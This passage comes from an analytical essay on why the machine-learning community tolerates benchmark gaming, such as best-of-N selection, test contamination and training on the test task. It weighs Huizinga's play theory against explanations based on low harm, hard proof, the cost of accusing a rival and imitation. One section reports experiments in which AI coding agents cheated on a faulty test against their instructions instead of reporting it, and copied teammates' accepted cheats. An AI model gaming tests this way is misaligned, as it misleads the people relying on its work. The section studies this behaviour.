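Buyers can also lose trust in public scores without becoming less tolerant of gaming. A buyer that stops believing the scores and builds a private test protects itself but does not punish the developer that gamed them. Hardy and colleagues found this response among engineers in 2024. Private testing may even help keep gaming tolerated, because the customers with the most expertise no longer need the leaderboard to be accurate and have little reason to complain.

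The record of sanctions shows no clear trend. Baidu's team and Pavel Pleskov were penalized in 2015 and 2020, when leaderboards had far less commercial importance than they do now. Arena became stricter about special versions after the Llama 4 affair, but it has kept developers' explicit right to test several private variants while its own valuation has risen roughly fivefold. Its permission for this practice has become clearer as the stakes have risen, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests.

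One organiser's decisions are weak evidence, and some of the companies Arena would have to restrain are its customers. Regulators will provide a more independent test, since they did not join the game and can fine companies that mislead them. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model and gives an EU regulator only the best score. If officials and other developers condemn this while still accepting the same selection on Arena, the boundary of the game affects how they judge the practice.

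## Explanations of tolerance that do not need play

Developers and regulators could judge the same practice differently even if neither group regards a leaderboard as a game. Developers may tolerate it because they know it seldom changes the rankings, lack proof against a rival, expect to lose by speaking up, or have seen colleagues do it without consequences. Each of these four explanations leads to a prediction that differs from Huizinga's.

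### Gaming may do little harm to rankings

Adaptive overfitting can be severe in theory. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. An entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, each of which scores close to 50%, and discards those that scored below 50%. The entrant then makes a final list by taking the most common answer to each question among the remaining lists. Those lists match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and taking the majority combines their small advantages. By a standard approximation, the final list would score about 61% on those 4,000 questions but only 50% on any others.

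Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. Their Ladder mechanism treats each team's submissions as follows:

1. The organiser works out the new submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
2. The organiser compares it with the team's best published error rate.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
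4. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old figure.

In symbols, if $E_t$ is the error rate of submission number $t$, $R_t$ is the published rate and $\eta$ is the step, then

$$R_t = \begin{cases} E_t \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } E_t < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the step is one percentage point and the published error rate is 20%, a submission with 19.6% errors leaves the leaderboard at 20%, while one with 18.7% changes it to 19%. The random-guessing attack gains very little under this system because most guesses don't change the published rate.

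The published rate can fall only a limited number of times, so a team can learn only a limited amount however often it submits. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test questions, Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's worst error grows no faster than $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$. On a leaderboard that shows every score, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Ladder's bound by only about 1.26, compared with ten for the leaderboard that shows every score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the Ladder's guarantee by adding randomness. But a team can weaken the guarantee by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so Baidu's 30 accounts would have been a problem for a Ladder too.

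When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed because there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that entrants overfit little when they use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best, because they are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

Researchers had expected more overfitting than later studies found. In 2014 *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* stated that Kaggle's public and hidden scores frequently revealed significant overfitting, but two studies from 2019 contradicted this. In one, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller pictures. Researchers had reused both benchmarks for almost ten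 years. The team took new pictures from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

The better models generally lost less accuracy on the new pictures. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. The order of the models barely changed. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they reproduced the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new pictures.

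The other study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and hidden scores in 120 Kaggle contests, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Even among the best entries, any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had larger gaps, which the researchers attributed to very small test sets or to public and hidden data that differed in kind. They suggested using at least 10,000 test examples as a safeguard. They did not study changes in rank, because near-equal entries can swap places by chance. Their result is therefore more reassuring about the scores than about the choice of winners, since a difference of less than a point can decide a prize.

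*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of automatic searches for the best training settings, did find the effect in about 40% of searches.

The harmlessness of test reuse cannot easily explain why researchers tolerated it before 2019, when many of them believed it was harmful. Sculley and colleagues write that they were "deeply surprised" by the results. Perhaps working engineers already knew from experience that their rankings held up. If not, they had another reason for tolerating test reuse.

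#### Models trained on web data

Moritz Hardt, who worked on several of these studies, has since written a book about why benchmarks succeeded, which Princeton University Press published in October 2026. In a summary for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet instead of locking them away as advised, yet the rankings still proved reliable. Hardt thinks benchmarks contribute to science through those rankings rather than through the scores.

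He thinks language models have broken this pattern. ImageNet's competitors mostly trained on the same pictures, whereas language models learn from huge and often secret collections of web text, so one may have had far more practice for a test than another. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this kind of practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). A developer might, for example, add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data without using any from the test itself.

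The researchers compared 56 models. For the same amount of computing, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions. The gap shrank to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance.

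Unequal practice also affects the order of the models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time. When all the models were given equal preparation for each test, tau rose to 0.76, which corresponds to about 88% agreement.

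*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports a similar result for models trained further in mathematical reasoning. These models' published scores averaged 27 points above those of the model they started from, but the lead nearly vanished once every model had adapted to the test. One group, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage. All these experiments used models small enough for academics to retrain, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

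Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show how much this practice distorts comparisons, yet they call it "not a malpractice" and treat it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by other researchers, explains how to do a version of it by scoring a sample of 10 million documents on their similarity to benchmark questions, training a program to predict those scores, and using it to filter the rest of the training data. Whether this is gaming depends on what the test is meant to measure, since a customer who needs multiple-choice questions answered loses nothing from it.

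If people tolerate gaming because it does little harm, they should become stricter when they learn that a practice changes the model rankings, even if it breaks no rule. Under Huizinga's theory, they could stay lenient as long as the rules and the contest survive. The mild response to training on the test task fits Huizinga's theory slightly better. But the evidence of harm is recent, and researchers who call a practice unavoidable may have given up on stopping it without forgiving it.

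### Gaming may be hard to prove

The most direct test for contamination is to search a model's training data for the test questions, but outsiders can rarely do this. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that, for most models, developers do not adequately report the overlap.

An outsider can instead prompt the model to produce examples from a task's training set, as *Task Contamination* (2023) did. A model that can do so has probably seen the task before, but failure is little evidence that it hasn't, because a model not trained to follow instructions cannot carry out the request at all.

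A more convincing method is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. To check that the two sets were alike, it showed people four old problems and one new one. They picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new problems were not harder.

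Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them at almost every model size, while the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models with large drops could still do mathematics; Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

A drop of this kind is good evidence that a score is inflated, but it doesn't show how that happened. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. This probability had a correlation of only 0.36 with the size of the drop. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the old test a fairly low probability, so its developers may have used similar problems without using the test itself. The Llemma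 models did about as well on the new test as on the old one, even though their developers had reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Contamination and inflated scores can therefore occur separately.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found further evidence that practice can look like memorisation. Newer models had no significant advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in their usual format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models outperformed older ones by about as much as on MMLU. Memorised answers would not explain why the advantage appeared only with the new format. Similarly, someone who tested only one model on the new pictures in the ImageNet study might have mistaken their greater difficulty for evidence of cheating.

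A careful researcher might keep quiet to avoid making a false accusation. Suppose one model in ten has trained on leaked questions, and a test flags 60% of those models but also 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 60 that trained on leaked questions and 90 that did not, so accusations based on this test alone would be wrong more often than right.

If lack of proof explains tolerance, penalties should rise sharply once the evidence is conclusive. Under Huizinga's theory, even an exposed cheat should get some leniency, at least compared with a spoilsport. The harsh treatment of Baidu's team, Pavel Pleskov and OB-1 supports the proof explanation, since in each case organisers had clear evidence of a broken rule. But the explanation covers only hidden practices. Arena's policy openly permits best-of-N selection, so lack of proof cannot explain why that practice is tolerated.

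### Accusing a rival may not pay

Even a laboratory with proof of a rival's gaming may prefer to stay silent. In a hypothetical example, ten laboratories compete on one leaderboard. The table uses invented numbers for the value of a position to one of them, Gorse. Gorse gains 2 points by gaming, whatever the others do, and loses 3 if it stays honest while the others game. A laboratory that accuses a rival loses 3 points through investigation, legal advice and scrutiny of its own scores. A successful accusation makes the leaderboard more trustworthy, which is worth 1 point to each of the ten laboratories.

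| Gorse's choice | Rivals are honest | Rivals game |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest and silent | 5 | 2 |
| Game and stay silent | 7 | 4 |
| Stay honest and accuse a rival | Nothing to report | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 |
| Game and accuse a rival | Nothing to report | 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 |

Gorse does best by gaming and staying silent, whether or not its rivals are honest. Every laboratory faces the same choice, so all of them game and get 4 points, although each would get 5 if they were all honest. A successful accusation would bring the ten laboratories 10 points in total, but the accuser would get only 1 of those points and lose 3 by speaking. Each laboratory therefore waits for another to speak, even though an accusation would benefit the group overall. Economists would call this situation a game, but nobody in it needs to think of the leaderboard as one.

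The first half of this argument is close to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people compete to raise it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists it among the standard criticisms of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues believed they had found an example because some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k. Goodhart's law explains why scores become inflated, but to explain why competitors who notice keep quiet, we also have to consider what they risk by making an accusation.

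The argument assumes that an accuser gains no more than anyone else. If moving up a place were worth more than 2 points to Gorse, Gorse would gain by accusing. Accusers should then come from just below the offender in the ranking as well as from the margins, where DeDeo expects them. This prediction fits Monk Z's exposure of OB-1 better than Cohere's complaint about Arena, which concerned the whole leaderboard.

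Organisers are harder to fit into the table because they do not compete for a place. Their reputation for accurate rankings gives them a reason to punish gaming, but Arena also earns income from the companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to tolerate gaming.

An organiser could test this explanation by accepting anonymous reports and paying for those that prove correct. If competitors stay silent because reporting would do them more harm than good, they should then report more. If they stay silent because accusations damage the trust on which a game depends, as DeDeo argues, many should still hold back, since an anonymous accusation damages that trust too.

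### Tolerance may spread by example

People may also excuse a practice because they have seen others get away with it. The most detailed recent experiments on this mechanism used AI agents, not researchers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by making its code return the answer the faulty test required.

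Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Cheating occurred in 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The contrast between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of seeing accepted cheats, because the teams were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That statement alone raised cheating considerably. A later experiment kept it constant and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file. Among agents running the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, 44% cheated when the file contained no accepted cheats and 96% did when it contained one. For gpt-4.1 the figures were 9% and 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials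 in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers that the label may act as permission, or that the cheat may simply show agents a method that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The drop supports the permission explanation, though 68% is still high enough to support the other. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

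After a teammate posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. If researchers behaved similarly, critics would have much more influence before an organiser approves a practice than afterwards, and Arena's explicit permission to test several variants would make that practice harder to challenge.

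There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to people. An agent has no career or reputation to protect, and it may copy whatever code is in front of it. The experiments used only programming tasks, and they measured cheating rather than willingness to excuse it in others. But Vaid cites earlier research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had done so. This makes the mechanism plausible for researchers, though nobody appears to have measured it among them.

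A habit learned by example should also be one that can carry over to settings outside the contest. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so the effect mostly disappeared. On Huizinga's theory, leniency should depend on being inside the game. If leniency instead spreads by example, an engineer who learned to accept gaming on a leaderboard might also accept it in a hospital's safety test.

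### Does the magic circle explain tolerance or rename it?

Saying that researchers tolerate benchmark gaming because they are inside a magic circle is circular if the only evidence for the circle is that they tolerate gaming. Such an explanation would fit any behaviour. The same objection applies to explaining tolerance by the unwritten ethos of a game. It also applies to the claim that researchers stay silent because accusing others has bad consequences for the accuser, if the only evidence of those consequences is that nobody speaks up.

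To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher has to establish how much a contest resembles play before looking at how people react to gaming. By Huizinga's formal conditions, Kaggle contests resemble play most and companies' own tables of results least, with Arena in between. If play makes people lenient, Kaggle should be the most forgiving. But Kaggle is stricter than Arena on best-of-N selection, the one practice that can be compared directly, because it allows only two final entries.

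A defender of Huizinga could correctly reply that strict rules are part of what makes Kaggle a game. But then play can explain both strictness and leniency, so the theory has to specify in advance which to expect. Huizinga's comparison of the cheat with the spoilsport does this, unlike the general claim that people relax their standards inside a game.

The following observations would help to separate the explanations.

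| Observation | If play explains tolerance | If the rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers learn that a permitted practice changes the order of the models | They stay lenient while the contest remains fair and uncertain | Little harm: they become stricter |
| A new test proves contamination beyond doubt | Exposed cheats still fare better than insiders who reject the leaderboard | Hard to prove: penalties rise to the level for stolen answers |
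| A leaderboard pays for accurate anonymous reports | Competitors still hold back | Accusing does not pay: competitors report one another |
| Engineers move from a leaderboard team to work outside any contest | They leave their leniency behind | Spread by example: they take it with them |

More than one explanation could be right, since a laboratory might lack proof against one rival and fear the consequences of accusing another. An experiment could separate their effects by giving researchers short descriptions of the same act and asking what penalty it deserves. In every version, a developer scores 27 variants of a model, publishes only the best result and sells the model to a hospital. Half the researchers read that the score came from a month-long contest with a winner, and half that it came from a test the hospital commissioned without any ranking. The experiment would also independently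 vary whether the selection changed the hospital's choice, how certain the evidence is and whether other developers had openly done the same.

The hospital faces the same risk in both settings, so a milder verdict on the contest would be evidence that play itself makes people lenient. If the setting made no difference once harm, proof and example were held constant, the magic circle would not help explain those verdicts. However, readers risk nothing by asking for a penalty, so the experiment could not show whether they would accuse a real competitor.
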